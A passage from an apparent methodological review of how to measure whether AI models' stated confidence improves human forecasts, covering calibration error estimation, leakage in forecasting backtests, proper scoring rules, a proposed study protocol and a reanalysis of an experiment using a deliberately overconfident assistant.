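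Guo and colleagues applied the method to an existing dataset of 5,524 people who had tried to identify deepfake videos. They scored probabilities with the Brier rule and treated the value of everything recorded about each video, including people's judgements and the AI's predictions, as 100%. The AI's predictions alone contained about 65% of that value and people's unaided judgements about 15%. The judgements people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, less than half the value of the predictions they had seen. Consistent overconfidence can't explain this loss, because the calculation assumes an ideal user who would correct for it. The total covers only seven hand-labelled features of each video, though, so it leaves out anything else a viewer might have noticed.

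The method can also be used to identify which of two equally accurate models would be more useful to people. Guo and colleagues recruited 421 people to estimate the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with help from one of two AIs. They disguised two of the six features of each house so that participants couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people understood. The AIs' average errors were nearly the same, at 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first AI's complementary value was almost twice the second's.

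Averaged over all conditions, the AI with more complementary information reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other AI. This difference was small, and the intervals overlapped. The gap was larger (6.9 versus 5.3) when the display highlighted the features where the AI added information. With the more informative AI, this display also reduced errors more than an ordinary explanation (5.9) or no explanation (6.0). Information that people lack is thus of little use to them unless they can tell where it is. Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept because they built the difference between the AIs into it.

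Evidence from less artificial tasks is mixed. Guo and colleagues report that complementary value predicted how much AI advice improved people's probabilities in a dataset of four tasks and 1,088 participants, but it did so only roughly. Questions about cities had the lowest complementary value, at 0.092, but people's mean squared error fell by 0.034 on them and by only 0.014 on census questions, where the value was 0.115. Four tasks are too few to establish a relationship.

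The same reasoning applies to progress on standard tests of AI models. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that better scores on a fixed test show that a model's output has become more valuable on its own, while the benefit to a user depends on how valuable that output is when combined with what she already knows. A model could improve greatly on questions its users can already answer without becoming more helpful to them.

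### The choice of payoff, small samples and missing first answers

The benchmark's results depend on the payoffs the researcher chooses, just as forecaster B's advantage over A grew or vanished with the penalty for a wrong action. A critic could object to this dependence. Supporters can reply that the value of information varies with the stakes, so a measure that ignored them would misstate that value for some people. Where the stakes are known, as in many medical decisions, researchers should base the payoffs on them.

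When payoffs are unknown, some conclusions still hold for every payoff. CDL gives an upper limit on the loss from miscalibration in any bounded task. Guo and colleagues also describe a way to rank two signals without choosing a payoff, by comparing them on simple two-action decisions with the threshold for acting set at every value between 0 and 1. If one signal is at least as good at every threshold, it is at least as good for every decision about that state. B passes this test against A. In many other pairs, each signal will be better at some thresholds, and ranking them will require knowing what the user has at stake.

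Small samples create a more serious technical problem, because overfitting makes people look worse at choosing when to follow the model than they are. If every case has its own text, a calculation that treats the sample as the full population will let the ideal user learn each case's answer from its text. In the worked example, the benchmark would rise from 74 to 100 and the available gain from 14 to 40. An ideal user who had to follow the model 70 times would score 90. The participant's reliance loss would fall to 0.25 and her discrimination loss would rise to 0.78, even though her decisions were the same.

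The main results in the reanalysis of the three experiments used this overfitted benchmark, which Guo and colleagues regard as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they grouped similar signals into clusters, let the ideal user see only which cluster a signal belonged to, and used held-out data to decide how many clusters the sample could support. For the law school questions, discrimination loss was still the main source of loss under the lower bound, which makes the finding more credible. A wide gap between the two bounds would mean that the experiment was too small to estimate the benchmark precisely.

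CDL has the same weakness. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between one-third and two-thirds. No two forecasts are identical, so the observed frequency for each one is either 0 or 1, and changing each forecast to that frequency would reduce its squared error by at least one-ninth. The CDL calculated from a sample of any size is therefore at least one-ninth, even though the true CDL is zero.

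Their solution is to assume that users round forecasts before acting on them, and to measure the loss with soft-edged bins. They prove that their version can be estimated from samples at nearly the best possible rate and still limits users' losses for any bounded payoff. The guarantee holds for users who round in the prescribed way. A program can do this, but a person who reads "fairly likely" probably won't. The problem is milder for models that state their confidence in a few round numbers, because the same forecast recurs many times.

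The benchmark also requires a record of what the person would have answered alone. Without it, researchers can't identify disagreements or calculate a reliance level. Hullman and colleagues recommend asking for the person's own prediction before showing the model's, as in one arm of the re-arrest experiment. This is easy to do, but it differs from ordinary use because few people write down a guess before consulting a chatbot, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it. Researchers can instead use other people's unaided answers to the same question, but those don't reflect what this particular person knew.

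Choosing between two recorded answers also describes forecasting poorly. Someone who thinks 40% and reads 80% may settle on 65%, which may be more accurate than either figure. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 framework may not suit such cases, and a person who combines the two probabilities well could exceed its benchmark. The 2025 version avoids this problem because its ideal user can report any probability. It also works for a traveller who has no idea whether the museum opens on Mondays. She has no first answer worth recording, so her benchmark is the best use of the model's output.

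## Which questions to ask and how to elicit honest forecasts

Under all three views of what to measure, researchers need questions whose answers they will eventually learn and participants who report what they believe. A participant who already knows an answer can't show whether the model's text helped her. A participant who is paid under the wrong rule may report 83% when she believes 90%.

### Trivia, expert cases and future events

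Most of the studies so far used trivia or exam questions, which are easy to obtain and have answers that researchers can check immediately. But a model may have already seen the test questions with their answers, which would make its confidence more reliable on the test than on its users' own questions. It isn't a problem if the model has only learned the relevant facts, since that is why people consult it. Participants may also know the answers or look them up online, and few people have to make a decision that depends on the answer to a trivia question.

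Expert cases, such as the Boston chest X-rays, are closer to real decisions. Hospital records are unlikely to be in a model's training data, and a later scan can be used to check the answer. But another doctor has to read that scan and can be wrong, and qualified participants are scarce.

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *ForecastBench*, a benchmark made entirely of questions about events that hadn't happened yet, so nobody could know the answers. Every two weeks their software drew 1,000 questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and data series on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. They also put 200 of the questions to people. The questions based on data series had eight deadlines, from a week to ten years ahead, so some answers won't be known until the 2030s.

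While a market question is open, ForecastBench scores a forecast $r$ by its squared distance from the crowd's probability $c$. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected Brier score is $(r-q)^2$ plus a constant, so ForecastBench's score ranks forecasters correctly when the crowd is right ($c=q$). It also penalises forecasters who depart from the crowd's probability because they know something the crowd doesn't.

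Outcomes can be ambiguous as well as slow to arrive. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites disputed settlements on the betting site Polymarket and an error rate of 1% to 5% when software resolves questions by searching the web. If 3% of outcomes are recorded incorrectly, events that a forecaster correctly puts at 99% will appear to happen only 96% of the time, and she will look overconfident.

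Some future events also aren't worth forecasting. Paleka and colleagues point out that ForecastBench leans heavily towards security and defence. About half of the 6,402 questions in its bank came from a single database of armed conflicts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats freshness and relevance to decisions as separate properties, because strictly controlling dates doesn't make a question resemble a choice anyone faces.

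Questions about a simulated world can be settled without waiting for real events. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), forecasters read a report on a strategy game at turn 60 and predict, for example, how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240. Software then plays the rest of the game and settles the question. Forecasters also answer questions about turn 60 itself, which helps to distinguish those who misread the report from those who forecast badly. So far only ten people have tried it, on 24 questions, and their pooled forecasts were about as good as spreading probability evenly over the possible answers, so the pilot has not yet shown that people can do the task well.

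| Questions | Is the answer already known? | Wait for the truth | Ambiguity | Closeness to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia and exams | Often by the model, sometimes by participants | None | Low | Low |
| Expert cases | Rarely, if the records are private | None, if a follow-up exists | Moderate | High |
| Unresolved events | No | Days to years | Moderate | Varies |
| Simulated worlds | No | Minutes | Very low | Low |

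Questions about future events were a poor choice for studying readers in 2024, because readers had little to learn from models' forecasts. The best model in Karger and colleagues' comparison with people had a Brier score of 0.122, even with access to crowd forecasts on market questions, and the median forecast of the general public scored 0.121. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, did better, at 0.096. By mid-2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. That comparison relies on extrapolation, because the human forecasts date from 2024. The leading system also combines several models with web search, so an ordinary chatbot may help readers less.

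### Leakage

To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers often backtest a model, which means asking it about past events as if they had not happened yet. Leakage occurs when information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the model.

Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being scored in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed yet. They found that at least 3.8% of one forecasting dataset and at least 10% of another needed no real forecasting for similar reasons.

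A model can also learn a question's outcome in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date as a guide for users, but they don't guarantee it. GPT-4o at first responded that it had no information about a presidential meeting, but it gave the correct date after Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was a month later than the official one. They concede that it might have guessed, because newspapers had already discussed the visit.

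Web search leaks far more answers, even with a date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on 393 resolved questions and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo. One of these pages was a missile database that its owners had first published in 2017 and kept updating, and another was an old article with a recent headline in its sidebar.

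El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of these pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly and 0.242 with clean pages. The clean pages did no better than no pages. The difference between the two scores overstates the harm in an ordinary backtest, because a model there would see clean and leaked pages together, and because all 93 questions had at least one page that gave away the answer. But the improvement from leaked pages is far larger than most differences between forecasters.

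Filtering the results with another model helps, but some leaks get through. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed such a filter and found that 1.37% still leaked. If a forecaster reads 50 results per question and the leaks are spread at random, about half of the questions will have at least one.

Even a small leak matters. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that leaked information pulls an honest forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is $1-w$ times the original, so the Brier score falls by a fraction

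$$1-(1-w)^2=w(2-w)$$

If a model's honest forecast would be 60%, but it gives 80% because it partly remembers that the event happened, its squared error falls by 75%.

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison can't establish leakage. They tested five leading models only on events from at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, which the models could not have memorised. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these events. Models have more information about the period close to their cutoff, so their forecasts get worse for later events, with or without leakage. A sudden drop in scores exactly at a known cutoff is better evidence of leakage, as is a comparison with a similar model whose training ended earlier.

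Age is a simpler problem. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, collected 2,256 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and sensibly dropped the ambiguous ones. All had resolved by the end of January 2025, so a current model may have read about every outcome. The dataset also scores confidence on yes/no questions against a target derived from the crowd. If the crowd gave the correct answer a probability $P$, the target is

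$$C=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\log_2(2P)}}$$

This is 0.70 when the crowd said 90%, and it can't exceed 0.73 even if everyone was certain. A model that matched the crowd exactly would therefore be marked as overconfident. Researchers who reuse these questions should score forecasts against the outcomes.

The most thorough remedy so far is to save the evidence while questions are still open. Tao, Li and Fan (*ForecastGym*, 2026) searched four services for information on 150 prediction-market questions every two days and stored the results. When they repeated the searches after the questions had settled, the results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, even with date filters on. The stored results also let them give different models identical evidence. Changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread across models, so a study of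 readers should also keep the evidence fixed.

A frozen archive of web pages can keep a model from seeing how an event turned out, but human participants may remember the outcome from the news. People therefore have to forecast public events before the events resolve. Archived evidence is still useful for tests with simulated readers whose training ended before the outcome.

Other people's forecasts can also leak into a model's forecasts. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt, and 26 of 122 were exact copies. Text based on copied market odds might well improve a reader's forecasts, but the improvement would come from the market rather than the model. Tao, Li and Fan therefore hid search results that showed a question's market price.

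### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 300 forecasts, all close to 70%, and an analyst sorts them into 10 bins of 30. By chance alone, the share of correct forecasts in a bin has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/30}=0.084$. ECE takes the absolute size of each gap, so bins that come out too high don't offset those that come out too low. The expected result is roughly

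$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}]\approx\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{|B_m|}}=0.80\times0.084\approx0.067$$

where $p_m$ is the true rate in bin $m$. A forecaster with no calibration error will therefore typically show an ECE of about 0.07, and about one time in twenty it will exceed 0.095. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated the same effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier with 200 forecasts and 15 bins.

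The bias is largest for the best-calibrated forecasters. Someone whose forecasts are 10 points off in every bin would show an ECE of about 0.11 in the same test, because chance errors rarely reverse a gap that large. The true difference of 0.10 between this person and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would then look like 0.04, so a small study may miss a real improvement in calibration. Quadrupling the number of forecasts only halves the bias, to 0.033, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 13,000 forecasts.

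Band and colleagues had human readers judge paragraphs on 1,008 questions and computed the expected calibration error (ECE) of the readers' forecasts using 10 bins. If those forecasts were independent, perfectly calibrated readers would have had an ECE of at most about 0.04, so the measured ECE of 0.116 reflects mostly real miscalibration.

Wide bins, by contrast, can hide miscalibration, because forecasts that are too high cancel out those that are too low. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never exaggerate it. For one image classifier, the customary 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, but the true error was at least twice that. People mostly forecast in round numbers, so analysts can often avoid this problem by giving each stated value its own bin, provided enough forecasts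 share that value.

Corrections for the small-sample bias work best on squared calibration error. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance would produce:

$$\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left[(\bar y_m-\bar p_m)^2-\frac{\bar y_m(1-\bar y_m)}{|B_m|-1}\right]$$

For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, this averages zero.

Ordinary ECE is harder to correct. Kumar and colleagues' method repeatedly adds random noise to the observed share of correct forecasts in each bin, measures how much the ECE rises on average and subtracts that rise. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the repeated random draws with a faster direct calculation. In the example with 300 forecasts, the correction would lower the average ECE only from 0.067 to about 0.04, because it treats gaps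 that arose by chance in the sample as partly real.

It is safer to report the observed expected calibration error (ECE) alongside the range that perfectly calibrated forecasts would produce. An analyst can estimate this range by simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities thousands of times and calculating the ECE each time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) requires this comparison in its evaluation protocol because the ECE's bias grows as groups get smaller.

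All these calculations assume independent forecasts, which studies of people rarely have. Some people are consistently overconfident, so 20 forecasts from one person carry less information than one forecast from each of 20 people. If each person gives $m$ forecasts whose errors have correlation $\rho$ with each other, the variance of an average increases by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 15 people, 20 forecasts each and $\rho=0.1$, the factor is 2.9, so the 300 forecasts are worth about 103 independent ones.

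Giving everyone the same questions can make the calibration estimate even less precise. If those 15 people all answer the same 20 questions and say 70% every time, the share of events that happen has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, even if each event really has a 70% chance. Recruiting another 1,000 people wouldn't reduce it, because there would still be only 20 outcomes. Karger and colleagues' public survey collected about 10,000 responses from 500 participants, who each answered 20 questions, but there were only 200 different questions in total.

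Different questions may also depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues point out that the result of the 2024 US presidential election affected many questions about 2025, so a forecaster who guessed the winner could look skilled on all of them. ForecastGym allows at most one question per event. Forecasts may still be clustered by person and by question, so the analysis should resample whole people and whole questions when it calculates confidence intervals, instead of treating each forecast as an independent observation.

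### What to ask for

Researchers can ask participants to estimate the probability that the model is right, to estimate the probability of a particular answer or event, or to make a choice with something at stake. The first question is suited to measuring the calibration gap, and Steyvers and colleagues used it. It makes little sense when the model's output is itself a forecast, because "a 70% chance of a strike" is neither right nor wrong. Asking for the probability of the event ("How likely is a strike by Friday?") avoids this problem. Researchers can ask this both before and after participants read the model's text, and they need the answer to calculate a participant's Brier score.

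Asking people to make a choice comes closest to the third view's decisions but reveals less about belief. Someone who takes an umbrella shows only that her probability of rain is above some threshold, which depends on how much she minds getting wet. A researcher can remove that dependence by offering two tickets for the same prize. One pays $5 if the strike happens, and the other pays $5 with a known chance of 60%. Anyone who wants the better chance of winning will choose the first ticket if she thinks a strike is more than 60% likely. The researcher can find her belief to within 10 points by offering the choice at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and paying out on one of the nine at random. But making nine choices per question takes far longer than giving one number.

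### Paying for honest answers

Awarding a prize to the best forecaster is a poor way to encourage honesty, because when many people compete, extreme forecasts that happen to come true beat honest ones. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning instead of making each one as accurate as possible.

The quadratic scoring rule pays each person according to her own Brier score, for example $1-(r-y)^2$ dollars for a report of $r$ and an outcome of $y$. Honest reporting maximises her average payment, as shown earlier. But a risk-averse person will accept a lower average payment to avoid a very low one, and she can do this by reporting a number closer to 50%.

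The distortion can be large. Suppose a person believes an event has probability $q$ and values a payment at its square root, which represents strong risk aversion. She chooses $r$ to maximise

$$q\sqrt{1-(1-r)^2}+(1-q)\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

If a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely, her best report is about 74%, and if she believes it is 90% likely, her best report is about 83%. If the events she considers 90% likely happen 83% of the time, she is overconfident, but her reports will look perfectly calibrated.

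The binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed in 2013, pays in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. The researcher draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the participant wins if her squared error is smaller. Her overall chance of winning is

$$1-q(1-q)-(r-q)^2$$

which is highest when $r=q$. She either wins the prize or doesn't, so her attitude to risk no longer matters as long as she prefers a higher chance of winning.

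In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson found that telling participants about the scoring rule's incentives made their reports less truthful. The false reports tended to be too close to the middle of the scale. When participants chose directly among the rewards that the rule offers, most didn't choose the one that is best for them in theory.

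Forecasters might be tempted to report probabilities near 50% because their chance of winning then depends less on the outcome. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and says so has a 96% chance of winning if it happens, but only 36% if it doesn't. If she says 50%, she has a 75% chance either way, which may feel safer even though her overall chance falls from 84% to 75%. Saying 70% lowers her overall chance by just one percentage point.

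As a practical compromise, researchers can tell participants, truthfully, that they have the best chance of a bonus if they report what they really think, and put the formula behind a link. Honest reporting is the best strategy under every proper scoring rule, so participants don't need the formula to know what to report. The compromise therefore need not conflict with Hullman and colleagues' requirement that participants know how researchers will score them. In a decision task, however, the best action depends on the payoffs, so researchers should explain them in full.

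### Round numbers, "fifty-fifty" and zero

Rounding does little harm to the Brier score. If people round to the nearest 10 points, their errors are spread over five points in either direction, which adds only about 0.0008 to the score. Rounding does more harm to ECE when bins have edges at 60%, 70% and 80%, because many forecasts fall exactly on an edge, and changing which bin includes that edge moves them all. Edges at 65% and 75% avoid this. Rounding also matters near the ends of the scale, where someone who thinks 97% may report 100%.

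A forecast of 50% can mean that someone considers both outcomes equally likely, or that she has no idea. Suppose a fifth of all forecasts are 50s that mean "no idea", and those events happen 70% of the time. These forecasts add 0.04 to the ECE, although the people who gave them weren't claiming to know the odds. Adding a "no idea" box next to the number lets researchers calculate the results with and without these forecasts. Researchers shouldn't report only the results without them, because a model that makes people admit their ignorance would then appear to improve the forecasts that remain.

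In an open-ended question, a participant can implicitly give the correct answer a probability of zero, for example by naming three people who might have written a book and leaving out the one who did. The log score for a probability of zero is negative infinity, so researchers who use it need a floor, like the 0.0001 that Band and colleagues used in training. The choice of floor affects the results. If 1% of forecasts hit it, a floor of 0.0001 lowers the average log score by 0.092, and a floor of 0.01 lowers it by 0.046. An "anything else" option makes the remaining probability explicit, but it gives participants the same credit whether or not they had thought of the right author. Yes/no questions scored with the Brier rule need neither a floor nor an "anything else" option.

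### Before and after, or separate groups

Asking people for a forecast before and after they read the model's text shows how far their forecast moved and in which direction. This design also needs fewer people. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one squared error, and suppose a person's two squared errors on a question have a correlation of 0.7. The variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-0.7)=0.6\sigma^2$, compared with $2\sigma^2$ for two uncorrelated errors.

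However, the first forecast can change the second. Someone who reads the text before making any forecast might say 70%, but someone who has just entered 40% may feel committed to it and move only to 60%. Asking twice can also suggest to participants that they should change their answer, and a second look at a question may improve a forecast without any help from the model. Comparing separate groups, one with the text and one without, avoids these effects, but it needs more participants and can't show who changed their mind.

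A study can ask each person for a first and a final forecast on a random half of her questions, and for only a final forecast on the rest. Researchers can then compare the final forecasts from the two halves to estimate how much asking for a first forecast changes the final one. To test the effect of stated confidence, two groups should read the same answer, one with the confidence and one without. Both groups then get any benefit from a second look, so it largely cancels out when they are compared.

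### A protocol for a small team

The following design tests whether a model's stated confidence improves people's forecasts. It takes about a month.

1. Choose 120 yes/no events that will resolve between 4 and 21 days after the survey, with no more than one question per underlying event. Prefer events that affect a decision someone has to make, such as whether a rail strike will go ahead. Leave out near-certainties, as ForecastGym does by dropping markets priced below 10% or above 90%. An event with a 5% chance has a Brier score of only 0.0475 if everyone says 5%, so there is little room to improve.

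2. Write down the source that will settle each question. Have two people check independently that the wording covers every outcome, and decide in advance when to void a question.

3. Generate and save all the model's answers on one day, from the same search results, with market prices removed. Make two versions of each answer that differ only in the stated confidence. Keep their lengths as similar as possible, because Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone makes people more confident.

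4. Recruit 240 people and assign each at random to one version for the whole survey. Switching between versions could make an unhedged answer seem surer by contrast. Give each person 20 questions, which took about an hour in Karger and colleagues' survey, where people also explained their forecasts. Collect everything within two days so that participants have seen similar news, and ask whether they looked anything up.

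5. Ask for the probability of the event, with a "no idea" box. Ask for a first forecast on 10 of the 20 questions, chosen at random for each person. On a few questions, add a bet with stated payoffs after the final forecast.

6. Pay a fixed fee, plus a bonus under the binarized rule for one randomly chosen forecast. Tell participants that honesty gives them the best chance of the bonus, and when to expect it.

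7. Register the analysis in advance. Make the main result the difference in Brier score between the two groups' final forecasts, with a confidence interval from resampling both people and questions. For ECE, reassign people to the two groups at random several thousand times and count how often a difference as large as the observed one appears.

This design yields 4,800 final forecasts, 20 per version for each question. The smallest difference it can reliably detect depends on how much the forecasts vary, which a pilot should measure. As a rough guess, suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 for squared errors on the same question, 0.05 for people's average scores, and 0.1 for the benefit of stated confidence across questions. The standard error of the main result is then about 0.013, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.035.

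That would be enough to detect a difference like the 0.06 between forecasters A and B, but probably not the 0.02 that B's reader lost by misreading its phrases. Even with unlimited participants, a study with 120 questions could reliably detect only differences of about 0.026 or more, so a team with money left over should write more questions before recruiting more people.

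## Whether model calibration can be separated from user skill

Suppose people who read model X's answers make better-calibrated forecasts than people who read model Y's. X may state its confidence more accurately, its readers may know more about the subject, or they may happen to discount its claims by the right amount. We can't tell which from the forecasts alone, because each forecast depends on the model's stated confidence, the user's own knowledge and the weight the user gives to each. Statisticians call this an identification problem because several explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

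### A regression on log-odds

The mixture is easiest to describe in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $L(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50%, 0.85 at 70% and 2.20 at 90%. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Let $c$ be the probability that the model states for a claim, $p$ the user's probability before she reads the answer, and $r$ her forecast afterwards. Then

$$L(r)=a+b\,L(c)+d\,L(p)+\varepsilon$$

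The coefficient $b$ is the weight she gives to the model's confidence. At $b=0$ she ignores it, and at $b=1$ she counts it in full. The coefficient $d$ is the weight she gives to her own earlier belief, and $a$ is any general tendency to believe claims, regardless of what the model says or what she thought before. The term $\varepsilon$ covers everything else, including the length of the answer.

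The traveller read "probably" as an 80% chance that the museum was open. If she had put the chance at 27% before she asked, because she remembered finding museums shut, then weights of 1 and $a=0$ give log-odds of $1.39-0.99=0.40$, which correspond to the 60% she settled on.

If the model and the user are both calibrated and have independent evidence, the best forecast has $b=d=1$ and $a=-L(\text{base rate})$, which avoids counting the base rate twice. If their evidence overlaps, the weights should be smaller. For example, if two people both say 70% on identical evidence, their combined forecast should be 70%, but adding their log-odds in full (with a base rate of 50%) would give 84%. If the model is overconfident, $b$ should be smaller still.

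A weight of 0.5 could therefore be a mistake with one model and a sensible correction with another. Outcomes are needed to tell which, and a second regression uses them:

$$L\bigl(\Pr(y=1)\bigr)=\alpha+\beta\,L(c)+\delta\,L(p)$$

The weights $\beta$ and $\delta$ are those that would have predicted the outcomes best, so $b-\beta$ measures how far the user over- or underweights the model. Psychologists have long compared people's weights with the best ones, using what they call the lens model. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bias, Information, Noise* that this requires knowing a lot about the forecasters and their evidence, so it suits the laboratory better than forecasting tournaments. A study that records each user's prior and shows her one answer meets much of that requirement.

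Even so, $\beta$ depends on the user as well as the model. A perfectly calibrated model will have a $\beta$ below 1 for users who already have most of its information.

### Two models and two users

Two hypothetical models give the same answers, 70% of which are right. One always states 90% confidence and the other always states 70%. Neither model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the models differ only in calibration. A user who knows nothing about the subject multiplies the log-odds of the model's stated confidence by 0.386. With the first model, her log-odds are $0.386\times2.20=0.85$, which is a forecast of 70%. With the second, they are $0.386\times0.85=0.33$, which is a forecast of 58%.

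Her forecasts after the overconfident model are perfectly calibrated. After the calibrated model they are 12 points too low, and her Brier score is $0.7\times0.42^2+0.3\times0.58^2=0.224$. A second user takes every number at face value, so this user's forecasts are calibrated after the calibrated model and overconfident after the other.

| User | After the model that says 90% | After the model that says 70% |
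|---|---|---|
| Multiplies log-odds by 0.386 | forecast 70%, ECE 0, Brier 0.210 | forecast 58%, ECE 0.12, Brier 0.224 |
| Takes the number at face value | forecast 90%, ECE 0.20, Brier 0.250 | forecast 70%, ECE 0, Brier 0.210 |

A researcher who tested only users of the first kind would conclude that the overconfident model is better for users, and would be right about the users tested. The ranking reverses when $b$ passes about 0.58. In a population of these two types, the overconfident model gives the better average Brier score only if at least 74% of users are discounters.

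A researcher with data from only one model can't tell how a user responds to its stated confidence. After seeing the overconfident model's answers, someone who ignores the stated confidence and says 70% out of habit makes the same forecasts as someone who multiplies its log odds by 0.386. The researcher can tell these users apart with data from the second model, because the first person still says 70% and the other drops to 58%.

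Pooling forecasts from different users also hides errors. In the example of the two people who both said 70%, one was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Their Brier scores are 0.13 and 0.29, which average 0.21, the same score as a single calibrated forecaster who always says 70%. Murphy's decomposition doesn't reveal these errors either if the analyst treats the two users as one person, because reliability and resolution are both zero. If the analyst groups the forecasts by user, both terms become 0.04 and cancel out. Only an analyst who knows who made each forecast can replace the two users' forecasts with 90% and 50%, which would lower the average Brier score to 0.17.

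### An experiment with a deliberately overconfident assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot helps people forecast, and whether it has to be a good forecaster itself. In November 2023 they recruited 1,152 people online and randomly assigned each to one of three assistants. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time. The good assistant had instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, such as starting from base rates and giving uncertainty intervals. The overconfident one was instructed to neglect base rates and be too sure of itself. The control group had an older, weaker model, DaVinci-003, which was instructed not to give forecasts.

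Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 participants after excluding people who failed an attention check or never used their assistant. Each participant forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead. The researchers measured error as the distance between the forecast and the true value, divided by the control group's standard deviation on that question after trimming extreme values.

| Quantity (December 2023) | Control | Good assistant | Overconfident assistant |
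|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers on a preprint server | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average error | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

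The good assistant cut the average error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, with no significant difference between them. One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the network's computing power), had an outsized influence on this result. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price and entered numbers that were far too low, but the median forecast was about 100,000 times higher in the overconfident assistant's group and so happened to be closer to the correct value. Without that question, the improvements were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the overconfident one, and the difference was significant. Excluding the question is reasonable and gives a more plausible result, but Schoenegger and colleagues decided to do so after seeing the data, and their preregistered analysis found no significant difference.

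The two assistants differed in much more than stated confidence, so this result isn't evidence that overconfidence does readers little harm. When Schoenegger and colleagues asked each assistant for a forecast directly, the good one overestimated sea arrivals by 20% and the overconfident one by 471%. For AI papers, the good assistant's forecast was 55% too low and the overconfident one's was 322% too high. The experiment changed the claim and the confidence together, so we can't use it to estimate $b$ in the regression.

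The participants also gave quantities instead of probabilities, so nobody can compute their calibration. They chatted freely with their assistant for up to 25 messages, so no two read the same text. They didn't record a forecast before the chat. The control assistant was less capable and was forbidden to forecast, and there was no group without AI. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* likewise notes that the study doesn't isolate the mechanism behind the improvement.

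Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. Some of the results could be explained equally well by the model giving people a number of roughly the right size. Few people know how many commercial flights operate in a day, so even a rough estimate may help a lot. The overconfident assistant's direct forecast for flights was 46% too high, yet its users had almost no error on the standardised scale, where the control group's wild guesses set the unit.

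The assistant's errors harmed the group's median forecast more than individual forecasts. Excluding the hash-rate question, the median's error was 0.15 in the control condition, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. Taking the median partly cancels mistakes people make separately, but not a mistake they all took from the same assistant.

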